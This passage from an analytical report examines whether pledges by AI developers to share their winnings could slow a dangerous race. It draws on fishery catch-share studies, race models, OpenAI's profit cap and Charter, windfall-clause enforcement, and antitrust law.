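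The set of fisheries may also understate the effect of ending a very intense race. *Do Catch Shares Increase Prices?*, a follow-up by Birkenbach, Kaczan and colleagues on the same 39 fisheries, left out the Alaskan crab program because it lacked monthly data. King crab seasons there had lasted about four days. The same paper cites the Peruvian anchovy fishery, the world's largest by volume, where the season grew from about 50 days to more than 100 within two years of introducing individual quotas, though that comparison had no control group.

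*Counterfactual Modeling of Multispecies Fisheries Outcomes under Market-Based Regulation* (Birkenbach, Lee and Smith, 2024) also notes that such comparisons typically identify a policy's net effect but not its mechanism. Catch shares often coincide with other changes, such as the end of limits on individual trips and a smaller fleet. The number of boats fishing for sablefish fell from 152 to 91, and for king crab from 243 to 70. Pfeiffer and colleagues found much the same results in most fisheries when they counted only boats that fished both before and after catch shares were introduced, so reckless crews leaving cannot explain most of the change in risk-taking.

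The 2017 study therefore supports the claim that guaranteed shares slow a race, and the weather studies support the claim that slower races are safer. Birkenbach and her coauthors suggest that catch shares may have saved the lives of a handful of fishermen, which is plausible, but data on season length cannot establish it.

### Rushing to qualify for a share

Shares can make a race worse before they take effect. In the Atlantic scallop fishery, the number of boats in the part of the fleet that later received individual quotas rose from 240 in 2002 to nearly 600 in 2006. Pfeiffer and colleagues attribute the growth in fishing to fishers trying to qualify for the shares they expected regulators to hand out. Regulators eventually set a cut-off date that excluded most of the newcomers.

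AI companies could similarly hurry to build a powerful model before the members of a pledge decide who counts as a serious competitor. The danger is greatest if shares depend on recent performance. Fishery regulators usually base shares on past catch, which rewards whoever fished hardest.

That practice also favors established firms. Mongabay's *Protecting fish and fishers* (2017) reports that the number of groundfish boats in the northeastern United States fell from 601 to 450 after catch shares began there, and that a fifth of the fishing operations received about 85 percent of earnings. In parts of Alaska, the right to catch halibut cost about $60 a pound. Owners who sell their shares receive compensation, but their crews may lose their jobs and receive none. But consolidation is not inevitable. Alaska limits how much one person can own and mostly bars corporations from buying shares,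 and in the West Coast sablefish fishery the concentration of permit ownership rose by less than 5 percent.

### How far the comparison carries over to AI

In a fishery, a regulator divides the catch before anyone goes to sea and each boat catches its own share, so no winner has to hand over money it already holds. Officials can also weigh the fish at the dock. Between 2008 and 2012, 16 to 25 percent of sablefish permits went over their limit each year, but the excess never exceeded 0.6 percent of the total allowance. A voluntary AI pledge would have no comparable check unless its members created one, and a captain's trust in an official quota is poor evidence that a company would trust a rival's promise.

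Catch shares also reduce competition more than most proposed pledges would. A boat gains almost none of its rivals' allowance by fishing faster, so the fisheries mainly show what happens when the contest ends. The equivalent for AI developers would be dividing the whole prize equally. Apart from the two-step change in the Gulf, the fisheries provide little evidence about a pledge to share 10 or 25 percent.

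The danger also falls on different people. Those who decide whether a fishing boat sails are often aboard it, so once the race ends they have strong personal reasons to stay in port when sailing is dangerous. An AI company has less reason to wait, because much of the harm from an accident would fall on people outside the company. Staying in port also keeps a crew safe, whereas waiting does not protect a developer from a disaster caused by a rival. AI developers may therefore respond less to sharing than fishing crews did.

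However, AI developers would have a reason for caution that fishing crews lack. An AI disaster would wipe out even the loser's promised payment, whereas a crew that sinks its own boat leaves everyone else's share of the fish intact. The fisheries and sports data cannot show how much more careful this would make people.

The prizes in all these studies were mostly money. Fishing and sport also bring pride and reputation, but landing the most sablefish does not give a captain lasting power over the rest of the fleet. These studies therefore cannot show how people respond to sharing when control is at stake.

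Fishing seasons and races also repeat. The students in the 1987 tournaments had twelve rounds to learn, and sablefish crews have had a new season every year to learn that their share would still be there if they waited for better weather. But the developers of the first very powerful AI system may have to decide how far to trust a pledge before anyone has seen one honored.

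## Whether the winner would pay

A sharing pledge has four stages: developers sign it, they race, one of them wins, and the winner pays. Payment comes last, but developers have to believe during the race that the winner will pay, because that is when they decide how much safety work to do. Reasons to default can arise at every stage after the signing.

### Where a pledge can fail

During the race, a developer with a long lead may want to withdraw from the pledge, as the windfall model showed. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of the proposal under English law, describes how a developer can also escape the pledge without withdrawing, by selling or licensing its nearly finished technology for a lump sum to a company that never signed. If the buyer acted in good faith, a court will not make the seller break that deal, and the later windfall goes to a company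 with no obligation to share it.

Once a developer has won, it no longer needs its rivals' caution. It may also have enough money to drag out a lawsuit for years or, in an extreme case, enough power to ignore the verdict. Even a winner that wants to pay may be unable to, because its government could tax the windfall first, take over the company or forbid payments to a foreign rival.

A simple calculation shows how large a promise can be before a selfish winner would break it. Suppose the winner owes $T$. If it refuses to pay, a court forces it to pay in full with probability $x$, and it also loses $L$ in legal fees, customers and staff, whatever the court decides. Paying is no more expensive than refusing if

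$$T \le xT + L \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad T \le \frac{L}{1-x}$$

If $L$ is 20 billion dollars and the court would enforce the debt 90 percent of the time, the winner would pay up to 200 billion, or 20 percent of a trillion-dollar prize. If the court would enforce it only half the time, the limit is 40 billion, or 4 percent. In most of the race models, the last part of a pledge reduces risk the most, but it is also the part a winner is most likely to withhold.

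### What doubt does to a promised share

Suppose each developer believes that any winner, including itself, would pay with probability $q$. A promised share of $S$ is then worth only $qS$ to the loser, and costs the winner only $qS$ on average. If enmity starts at 1, the effective enmity is

$$\frac{1-2qS}{1-qS}$$

The table applies this to a promise to split the prize equally, using the 2013 race model with two teams that know each other's capabilities.

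| Believed chance of payment | Effective enmity | Risk of disaster at $\mu = 0.5$ | Risk of disaster at $\mu = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 90 percent | 0.18 | 32% | 9% |
| 80 percent | 0.33 | 52% | 16% |
| 50 percent | 0.67 | 75% | 30% |
| 25 percent | 0.86 | 81% | 37% |
| 0 | 1 | 83% | 42% |

At $\mu = 0.5$, a 10% doubt that the winner will pay brings back more than a third of the original risk. With a 50% doubt, the pledge reduces risk by only a tenth as much as it would with full trust.

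In Tan's deployment model, developers need even more confidence that the winner would pay. With the milder of the two catastrophes described earlier, an equal split delays deployment long enough only if developers think payment is at least 80 percent likely. With the worse one, they must think it is nearly 98 percent likely.

Doubt about whether the winner would pay also weakens a pledge to good causes. In the main example from Bova and colleagues, donating half the prize lowers the risk from 23 to 14 percent. If the firms think the winner is only 50 percent likely to donate, the risk is 19 percent.

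These figures assume that a developer considers itself only as likely to pay as its rival. A developer that privately plans to refuse would keep the whole prize if it won, so its effective enmity is $1-qS$. Even if it fully trusted its rival to pay, an equal split would only halve its enmity.

Developers could try to make up for doubt about payment by promising a larger share. If payment is 80 percent likely, the promised share has to be 50 percent to be worth 40 percent to the loser. But the winner would also be more tempted to escape a bigger debt, so the higher promise may lower $q$.

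### OpenAI's profit cap

The closest thing to a working windfall clause was OpenAI's profit cap. When OpenAI, then a nonprofit, created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it limited what investors could earn, and any profit above the limit was to go to the nonprofit for charitable use. Cullen O'Keefe, the lead author of GovAI's report on the windfall clause, called the two arrangements similar in many ways in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O’Keefe* (2020). He was working at OpenAI by that year.

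OpenAI ended the cap before it paid anything out. On October 28, 2025, it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a duty to advance a stated mission. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that all shareholders now own ordinary stock, which grows in value with the company without a cap. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26 percent stake, worth about 130 billion dollars at the time, and a warrant, which gives it a right to additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

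Whether the Foundation gained or lost from the new terms depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. OpenAI has not disclosed the total that the old caps would have let investors take, but suppose it was one trillion dollars. If the company were worth 1.2 trillion, the Foundation would have received 0.2 trillion under the caps, while its 26 percent stake would be worth 0.31 trillion. At 10 trillion, it would have received 9 trillion under the caps, compared with 2.6 trillion plus whatever the warrant adds under the new terms. The new terms are therefore better for the Foundation if OpenAI has ordinary success, but probably much worse if it has the extreme success that a windfall clause is meant for.

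Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by a group of critics, concludes that the public lost out unless the stake and the warrant together match the expected value of the old rights. There is still a case for the exchange, since the old promise might never have paid anything. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote that the nonprofit now had a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives. By September 2026 the stake was worth close to 200 billion dollars, and the Foundation planned to spend at least a billion within a year, according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

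OpenAI removed the cap without breaking a contract. The nonprofit's board approved the change unanimously, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object. Investors had strong leverage because OpenAI still needed money to compete. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*, SoftBank could have cut its planned investment from $30 billion to $20 billion if the conversion had failed. The conversion changed more than the cap, so the $10 billion difference can't be attributed to the cap alone. But the case suggests that a pledge can fail well before anyone wins the race, with everyone's formal consent, because competing is expensive.

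Other promises that depended on OpenAI's success were also dropped. OpenAI's new structure no longer reserves AGI for the nonprofit to govern. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to lapse if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traced this term through OpenAI's published statements and found that it apparently ended in April 2026, before anyone had triggered it. Because these terms all come from one company and were affected by the same pressures, they are weak evidence of how often such promises fail elsewhere.

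There is no public evidence that the cap made OpenAI or its rivals more careful. It paid nothing to other developers, so it could reassure them only if they valued the nonprofit's work. The nonprofit has affected safety decisions through its safety committee's authority over releases, not through the division of profits. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested delays to two models. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the money could discourage caution, because the warrant rewards the Foundation for a rapid rise in OpenAI's value.

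### The promise to help a rival

OpenAI made a different kind of promise in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles reproduced in ETO AGORA's archive of AI governance documents. Concerned about a late race "without time for adequate safety precautions," OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

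The rival would gain OpenAI's help and lose a competitor, but no money would change hands. If rivals believed the promise, it could slow a race more directly than a shared prize would, because a careful leader would no longer have to fear that OpenAI would overtake it.

The promise used to have stronger legal backing. Under the old operating agreement, the company's duty to the Charter's principles took precedence over any obligation to make a profit (*What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*). In the 2025 restructuring, Delaware's attorney general secured a commitment that the new company would use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission (Delaware News, 2025). The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) has weaker wording, requiring the company to publish the Charter and describing it as containing the principles the company will use.

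*Not For Private Gain* argues that the promise would legally bind OpenAI only if the company put it in its certificate of incorporation, which it has not done. A rival would also have trouble enforcing the promise. A San Francisco court can hear disputes under the California agreement, but the only parties to that agreement are OpenAI and the state.

In *Our principles*, published in April, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he does not promise to stop competing or to assist a rival. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That may be premature, since the Charter's promise to do so was still on OpenAI's website in September. OpenAI has said little about how it now regards the promise,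 and it would presumably decide for itself whether a rival was "value-aligned." It has never publicly invoked the clause, so there is no sign that the clause has affected anyone's safety work. A rival that based its own caution on the promise would be taking a considerable risk.

### Founders' fortunes and public funds

Founders can pledge their own wealth without asking investors. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Sam Altman signed the Giving Pledge in 2024, in which wealthy people promise to give away at least half of their wealth. The Giving Pledge is a moral commitment, not a contract, and Amodei's essay doesn't name anyone who could enforce the Anthropic founders' promise.

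Such pledges affect the people who make the decisions but cover only a small part of the prize. If founders owned 15 percent of a company and gave away 80 percent of their stake, they would be giving away 12 percent of the company's value. They would also choose the causes, and a founder who cares about particular causes may want to win even more, because a winning rival would fund different ones. No evidence links these pledges to safer development.

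In 2026 the discussion moved to public ownership. OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI developers and companies that use AI, and could distribute the returns to American households (SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI would donate shares to help start the fund, between 1 and 5 percent of the company according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* (2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), the goal was for other labs to hand over a similar stake. Anthropic had separately argued for "universal pre-distributive capital accounts," with priority for people whose jobs AI might disrupt.

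None of this was binding. In July, Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part. In September, Not For Private Gain still treated the plan as a proposal and noted that OpenAI had not said whose shares it would give. If the shares came from the Foundation, a charity would be paying and OpenAI's other investors would give up nothing.

A 5 percent stake would hardly change the race, even if every lab contributed and the payment were certain. In the 2013 model with two teams, public information, full enmity and $\mu = 0.5$, it would lower the risk of disaster from 83.3 to 82.5 percent, and only if developers valued the public's money as much as their own. Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which he filed in June, would put 50 percent of the voting shares of US AI companies into a public fund. Voting shares carry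 control as well as money, so the bill would also share control, a part of the prize that a profit pledge leaves out.

### Contracts and the windfall clause

GovAI proposed a contract. In the version O'Keefe described, a firm's obligation begins when its profits exceed one percent of gross world product, the combined output of all countries, and rises through brackets like an income tax. Much of the legal work behind the report concerned whether directors may sign such a contract, given their duties to shareholders. O'Keefe concluded that they may. American courts rarely second-guess a business decision that directors make in good faith, and they judge its cost by what the directors could expect when they made it. Similarly, a company that grants stock options can end up paying out a fortune even though the decision to grant them was proper.

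This leniency makes it easier to sign a clause but does not make anyone pay, and it would probably also protect later directors who chose to fight the claim in court. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* argues that breaking the contract would usually be cheaper, because the chance of a full judgment is low. English courts disregard losses that they consider "remote speculation," and a claim that a company is about to earn more than one percent of the world's output may sound absurd before it happens. The charity would have to prove this with evidence that the developer controls.

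Writing a huge sum into the contract might not help, because courts can refuse to enforce a penalty. In *Crispo v. Musk* (2023), a Delaware court held that a merger target can't enforce a contract term that lets it collect the premium its shareholders lose when a buyer backs out, because the target itself suffers little direct harm (Aggarwal, Choi and Min, *Contractual Remedies in Mergers*, 2026). A fund that sued on behalf of humanity could face the same argument. Delaware's legislature changed the rule in 2024, but only for mergers, so the change would not cover a windfall pledge.

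Better drafting can resolve some of these objections. The parties could agree in advance that a panel of experts will determine what a breach has cost, though developers would push for experts who doubt that a windfall is coming. The recipient should also give something in return, since English courts will not order a party to carry out a promise it made for nothing. Rivals who promise to pay each other meet this condition, although payments between competitors might attract antitrust scrutiny.

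*Opportunistic Breach of Contract*, by Parisi, Porat and Bix, discusses a rule in American law that lets courts take away the gains from a deliberate and profitable breach. This would address the problem of low damages, but a winner that only has to give back what it saved still has a reason to breach, because it might not lose the case. The rule raises $x$ in the formula for the largest credible promise, but it removes the limit on that promise only if enforcement is certain.

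Firms could also spend more or move money around to shrink the profit on which the obligation depends. O'Keefe came to prefer a trigger based on the company's market value, which managers have less reason to push down.

### Shares, trusts and taxes

If a developer hands over shares before the race ends, nobody has to decide to pay afterwards. The recipient already owns part of the company, so a winner that wanted to default would have to take property away from a shareholder. Courts are also more willing to order a company to deliver shares than to pay money, at least when the recipient could not buy equivalent shares elsewhere.

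However, a shareholder in one lab wants that lab to win, which is the problem with OpenAI's warrant. A shareholder with equal stakes in all the leading labs would not care which of them finished first, though it might still want the whole industry to go faster. Shares also do not help if the winner moves its most valuable technology into another company, unless the agreement forbids that or gives the shareholder a stake in the new company too.

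In a trust, trustees hold the shares or the right to payment and have a legal duty to the beneficiaries. O'Keefe's interview describes a Windfall Trust that would make as many people as possible equal beneficiaries, perhaps with a separate trust for every 100,000 people, which would mean about 80,000 trusts worldwide.

A trust's trustees can give away what they are supposed to protect. OpenAI's nonprofit held the right to all profit above the cap, and its own board agreed to replace that right. This is more likely when trustees also sit on the company's board. A year after the restructuring, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors did so, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review. Independent trustees and an outside supervisor would help. For example, California's attorney general must receive 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change in the company's control or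 mission. That requirement does not cover a sale of the Foundation's ordinary shares, so a supervisor's powers would have to explicitly cover the trust's assets.

A tax does not require the winner's consent, and it reaches companies that never signed a pledge. But a government can change the tax after the race, perhaps under pressure from a winner that has become very powerful. The revenue also goes to the country that collects it, so people and rivals elsewhere would have no claim to it. O'Keefe suggests reducing a firm's windfall obligation when it pays a suitable tax. This would keep firms from paying twice, but if the money is also meant to cross borders, negotiators would have to decide which taxes count.

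A government that takes shares instead of cash also faces a conflict between owning a company and regulating it, which Abdullahi (2026) raises in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. This was already a practical concern in July 2026, when OpenAI was discussing the stake while the White House was deciding when the company could widely release its most powerful models. Ma (2026) reports that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, opposed Sanders's bill but acknowledged that the idea appealed even to conservatives. An independent fund with no say over regulation could hold the shares. That would reduce the conflict but not remove it, because the government's budget would still benefit from a faster release. None of these arrangements would work in a race between governments, because no court or tax office has authority over both sides.

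## What the evidence implies for the terms of a pledge

Even a pledge that the winner is certain to honor can fail to slow a race if the amount is too small or the money goes to the wrong recipients. Drafters have to settle the amount, the recipients, the safety conditions and who must sign. They can get fairly specific guidance on the amount from the models, but the other choices rest more on argument than on measurement.

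### The amount

The table lists the smallest share that achieves a particular goal in each model, assuming the winner is certain to pay and enmity comes only from money. The last column is for donations that every developer values at 75 cents on the dollar (a donation enmity of 0.25). Many figures are calculations from the models' formulas, and those for Gan's model are interpolations.

| Model | Goal | Paid to losers | Donated instead |
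|---|---|---|---|
| Alder and Birch | Full safety work by both is an equilibrium | 25% | 40% |
| Alder and Birch | Full safety work is best whatever the rival does | 42% | 77% |
| Developers that imitate success, 60 percent setback risk, $v = 1.5$ | Safe development spreads | 33% | 57% |
| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, middle range of danger | Constant racing is not an equilibrium | 33% | 57% |
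| 2013 race, two teams, $\mu = 0.5$, public information | Risk falls by half, from 83% | 43% | 80% |
| The same race, private information | Risk falls by half, from 83% | Nothing below 50% | Nothing below 100% |
| Gan, three labs | Risk falls by half, from 75% | About 45%, split between two losers | About 56% |
| Stafford and colleagues, tied states | Both wait until deployment is safe | 46% | 89% |
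| Tan, milder catastrophe | No deployment before the two jointly break even | 40% | 80% |
| Tan, worse catastrophe | The same | 49% | 98% |

Estimates of the share needed differ partly because the pledges have different goals. Removing the temptation to overtake a careful rival takes a smaller share than keeping a firm careful when its rival is reckless. The developers also have different things to lose. Gan's labs own companies that a catastrophe would destroy, so they respond to donations almost as strongly as to payments between labs. Tan's developers have to recover the cost of deployment from what they keep, so a donation must be exactly twice as large as a payment to the rival. When information is private and luck plays no part, strong teams still race to stay ahead of careless weak ones, and almost no pledge has much effect.

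No share below a quarter achieves any of these goals. With two developers, an equal split achieves all of them except possibly the one with private information, where full safety is an equilibrium but not the only one. An equal split requires the winner to give up more of the prize as the number of developers grows, from two thirds with three developers to four fifths with five.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the required share rises with the cost of a catastrophe, which nobody can observe in advance. If drafters set the share at 40 percent expecting the milder catastrophe but faced the worse one, developers would start to preempt each other when the prize reached about an eighth of the value that would justify it. Aiming close to an equal split is therefore safer than fine-tuning the share.

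The example schedule in GovAI's report falls well short of these amounts. A firm owes nothing on annual profit up to 0.1 percent of gross world product, 1 percent on profit between 0.1 and 1 percent of that product, 20 percent on profit between 1 and 10 percent of it, and half of anything above that. In one of the report's examples, a firm that makes a profit of 5 trillion dollars in 2060, when gross world product is 268 trillion, owes 488 billion, or about 10 percent of its profit.

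The next table shows how the schedule would affect risk in the 2013 race with two teams, public information, full enmity and $\mu = 0.5$, assuming that the annual profit represents the whole prize and donation enmity is 0.25. Without a pledge, the risk is 83 percent.

| Profit as a share of world product | Share of profit owed | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.9% | 83% |
| 2 percent | 10% | 82% |
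| 10 percent | 18% | 81% |
| 50 percent | 44% | 74% |

The headline rate of 50 percent overstates the pledge's effect. Developers compare total payoffs, and the lower brackets reduce the total they would owe. Even a rate of 80 percent on profit above 1 percent of world product would take only 40 percent of a profit equal to 2 percent of world product.

GovAI offered the schedule as an illustration and designed it for purposes other than slowing a race. The schedule is meant to ensure that a firm always gains by earning more, and its small early payments give the firm practice and provide evidence that it meant to be bound. A drafter could keep rising rates for those reasons, but slowing a race would require much higher rates and a lower threshold.

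Higher rates would also make the pledge much more expensive to sign. GovAI estimated that signing would cost a firm with a 1 percent chance of earning that 5 trillion dollars every year from 2060 about 650 million dollars in present value. If the firm pledged half its profit, had a 25 percent chance of the windfall and expected it in ten years, the same method would put the cost at about 2.2 trillion dollars. GovAI's argument that directors may lawfully sign depends on a low expected cost and excludes imminent windfalls. The labs closest to winning may therefore have the weakest legal basis for signing a strong pledge.

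### The recipients

A pledge can pay both rivals and the public. In the first table's 2013 race with public information, the winner can also halve the risk by paying its rival 25 percent of the prize and donating 33 percent to the public. That leaves the winner with 42 percent, twice what it would keep if it halved the risk by donating alone.

A donation can make the race worse if the winner chooses the causes. Critics of the windfall clause argue that it could take money from a broad group of shareholders and give control of it to one chief executive. An executive who owns a few percent of the company might direct half its profits. Many technology executives also have strong political views, and the prospect of a rival spending trillions on the opposite side could give them another reason to race.

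An invented example shows how large this effect could be. A chief executive owns 10 percent of a company racing for a prize of 100, so a safe win is worth 10. A rival's safe win is worth 5, because the executive also owns shares that would rise with the rival's profits. Enmity is therefore 0.5, and the 2013 model gives a 23 percent risk of disaster for two teams with public information and $\mu = 2$.

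Now suppose that the winner must donate half the prize to causes its chief executive chooses, and that each executive values control over a donated dollar at 50 cents. Winning is worth 5 in profit and 25 in influence. Losing is worth 2.5, because the rival's shareholders have half as much to divide and the loser cares nothing for the rival's causes. Effective enmity rises to 0.92 and the risk to 39 percent. If that half instead goes to the same independent fund whoever wins, and each executive values the fund's work at 10 cents on the dollar, winning is worth 10 and losing 7.5, and the risk falls to 12 percent.

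The reply to the critics is to take the choice away from the winner. GovAI already proposes that a separate distributor receive the money, and describes three possible designs. In the first, a panel of experts would make grants to the projects that do the most for human welfare. The managers would come from different countries and could not approve grants that mainly benefit their own, and an outside party would have a contractual right to sue them. The second is the Windfall Trust, which would benefit everyone alive. It could pay ten billion people about $49 each out of the $488 billion. The third is a fund that would use AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals, with governments, AI firms, development experts and elected representatives on its board.

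Some details of these designs could weaken the effect on a race. To win firms' support, GovAI suggests letting them influence the spending. That does no harm if every signatory has an equal say and they settle the purposes before the race, but giving influence only to the winner would again reward winning the race. The development fund could also let the winner deduct donated AI services from what it owes. If those services were valued generously, the pledge would really cost the winner less.

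The remaining difficulty is that developers must value the fund's work, and nobody has measured donation enmity for any AI company. Drafters could ask the leading developers to rank possible recipients privately and choose one that none of them ranks low.

### Safety conditions

An unconditional pledge pays a reckless loser as much as a careful one. In the Alder and Birch example with a 30 percent share, a firm that expected its rival to cut corners did better by cutting them too (35 against 31.5). If a firm that cuts corners instead loses its claim and the winner keeps the money, a careful firm owes a reckless rival nothing when it wins, and its expected gain rises from 31.5 to 38.25. Full safety work then becomes the best choice whatever the rival does, and the share needed for this falls from 42 to 24 percent.

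The benefit depends on auditors judging breaches accurately. If they catch every breach but also disqualify a careful loser more than about 21 percent of the time, it is again an equilibrium for both firms to cut corners. If they never disqualify a careful firm, they need to catch only slightly more than half of the breaches. In this example, a percentage point of wrongful disqualification does more than twice as much harm as a percentage point of missed breaches. Payment should therefore be the default, with the burden of proof on whoever alleges a breach.

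If a safety lapse meant forfeiting a share of the gains, the winner would have a motive to allege one, because it would keep the forfeited share. It could find some lapse in any rival's records, and a developer that foresees this will trust the pledge less from the start.

Sending forfeited shares to a third party removes the winner's motive. If neither firm cares about the recipient, the condition also tolerates more error, and still works when auditors wrongly disqualify a careful loser up to 44 percent of the time. But if the firms value the recipient's work at 75 cents on the dollar, forfeiting a share hardly hurts them, and the condition achieves nothing. A national treasury might be a better recipient for this purpose than the pledge's own charitable fund.

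Outsiders should also be able to check whether the trigger has been met. They could do so with Tan's proposed deposit, which a developer forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. Tan compares the deposit to catastrophe bonds for cyberattacks, which pay out based on measurable features of an incident instead of the full damage. But a deployment certificate would not be enough for a sharing pledge, because a losing developer may never deploy anything. Its claim to a share would have to depend on audits during development, and the findings would have to be final before anyone knows who has won.

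Those audits would have to cover systems that a company uses only internally. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*'s model, breaking an agreement on pace becomes more attractive as the delay between developing a capability and deploying it grows. The same delay would give a company time to breach a safety condition and win before anyone noticed.

### Who has to sign

A firm that pledges alone takes on a cost without becoming more careful. If only Alder promises the loser 30 percent, Alder still gets nothing when Birch wins, so it still gains by cutting corners. Both firms cut corners, and Alder's expected payoff is 24.5 instead of the 35 it would be without the pledge.

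Bova and colleagues propose an assurance contract, which takes effect only once every competitor has signed. Economists developed these contracts for public goods, where each contributor worries that they will pay and others won't. Alder could sign first without risk, because it would owe nothing if Birch never joined.

The drawback of this protection is that any one developer can block the pledge. A firm with a long lead, which expects to pay, and a reckless firm that does not believe in the danger are the most likely to refuse. Drafters also have to define who counts as a competitor. A list of named companies is clear but soon out of date, while a rule that includes every serious developer leads to disputes about who is serious. Drafters could suspend the pledge if an outsider caught up with the members, but each member would then have to consider that it might lose its promised share late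 in the race.

GovAI's clause can bind a firm whose rivals have not signed, and investors may prefer rivals that keep all their profits. The more public-spirited firms would then find it harder to raise money and be less likely to win. GovAI says the clause may not be worth pursuing if such incentives prove unavoidable. It hopes that goodwill will offset some of the cost, and cites a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 percent lower wages than firms with a poor one. It would be unwise to count on AI researchers accepting anything like that difference in pay.

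Payments between signatories shift returns among their investors without reducing the total, whereas donations reduce the return at every signatory. Suppose one lab has a 50 percent chance of winning, two others have 25 percent each, and the winner splits 45 percent of the prize equally between the two losers. The leader's expected share of the prize falls from 50 to 39 percent, and each other lab's rises from 25 to 31 percent. A safer race could more than repay investors for either kind of pledge, but a firm outside the pledge would benefit from the same safety without giving anything up.

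GovAI tentatively suggests paying the pledge in shares and letting the firm raise new money through a class of stock with a prior claim on the windfall. This would protect new investors, but it could also give the firm a way out of the pledge. If a company with 100 shares promises half its profits and later issues 300 exempt shares, the pledge shrinks to an eighth of its profits. Applying the obligation to all shares would prevent this, but investors' original objection would remain.

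### Competition law

American antitrust law is much more lenient toward cooperation on safety than cooperation on profits. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices, limit output or divide markets, whatever the justification. They judge most other agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason," which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

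Felstead thinks joint safety testing and sharing incident reports would probably survive an antitrust challenge. A contract to pause development when a model fails a safety test is riskier, because a court might treat it as a limit on output. Using a common auditor with objective tests would give the labs a better argument for the more lenient standard. If a law required the pause, complying with it would not violate antitrust law.

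Felstead does not analyze profit-sharing, but the reasoning suggests that payments between rivals would carry a serious antitrust risk. Federal antitrust agencies warned in guidelines issued in 2000 that a collaboration can harm competition by combining the participants' financial interests or reducing their incentive to compete independently. Paying the loser is meant to reduce that incentive. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, which left companies with less guidance but did not change the underlying law.

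Older court decisions support the same conclusion, though not uniformly. In *Citizen Publishing v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled against two Tucson newspapers that had fixed prices and pooled their profits. In *California v. Safeway* (2011), a federal appeals court declined to treat supermarkets' temporary revenue-sharing agreement during a labor dispute as automatically illegal. Even the rule of reason may not help AI companies much. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the defense that competition would endanger public safety, and AI companies would need to make a very similar argument.

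Donations to an independent fund look safer under antitrust law, since no money passes between competitors. According to GovAI, the Federal Trade Commission has accepted that joint corporate responsibility programs can benefit society without harming competition. But GovAI also warns that a public fund with large, actively managed stakes in several competing AI firms could attract scrutiny.

Companies could ask the Justice Department in advance how it would respond to a proposed pledge. A favorable reply would not stop private plaintiffs from suing, and they bring most antitrust suits. A draft bill that Felstead discusses would protect exchanges of information and assistance about the risks of frontier models, but it does not obviously cover payments. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures the more lenient test and can spare them triple damages,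 but an agreement only to share winnings is not research. Protecting payments between rivals would probably require a separate statute. Companies in other countries would also have to satisfy their own competition laws.

### One set of terms

Suppose three leading labs agree that the winner will keep 40 percent of the prize, pay the other two a combined 30 percent, and give 30 percent to a public fund. If each lab values the fund's spending at 75 cents on the dollar, the probability of catastrophe in Gan's model falls from 75 to about 30 percent. In the 2013 model, with three teams and public information, the risk falls from 53 to 26 percent at $\mu = 2$, but only from 88 to 69 percent at $\mu = 0.5$. These figures assume that payment is certain and that money is the only source of enmity. The table lists the terms that would accompany this division and the weakest point of each.

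| Choice | Illustrative term | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | The winner gives up 60 percent of its AI profits, with no large exempt band | Leaves a high risk when labs are closely matched |
| Safety costs | Labs deduct audited safety spending before calculating the share | Labs may relabel ordinary research as safety work |
| Payment to rivals | Half of the pledged money goes into one fixed pool for the other signatories | Probably needs a change in competition law |
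| Payment to the public | The other half goes to an independent fund, with purposes that all signatories agree on before the race | If labs do not value the fund's work, the risk at $\mu = 0.5$ is 80 percent instead of 69 |
| Safety condition | A lab loses its claim after a serious breach that auditors confirm before anyone has won; the money goes to a national treasury | Auditors may miss breaches involving internal systems |
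| Participation | The pledge takes effect when every lab on a named list has signed | One refusal blocks it, and new competitors are not on the list |
| Investors | Shares issued later carry the same obligation | Labs may find it harder to raise money, and investors may press them to drop the pledge |
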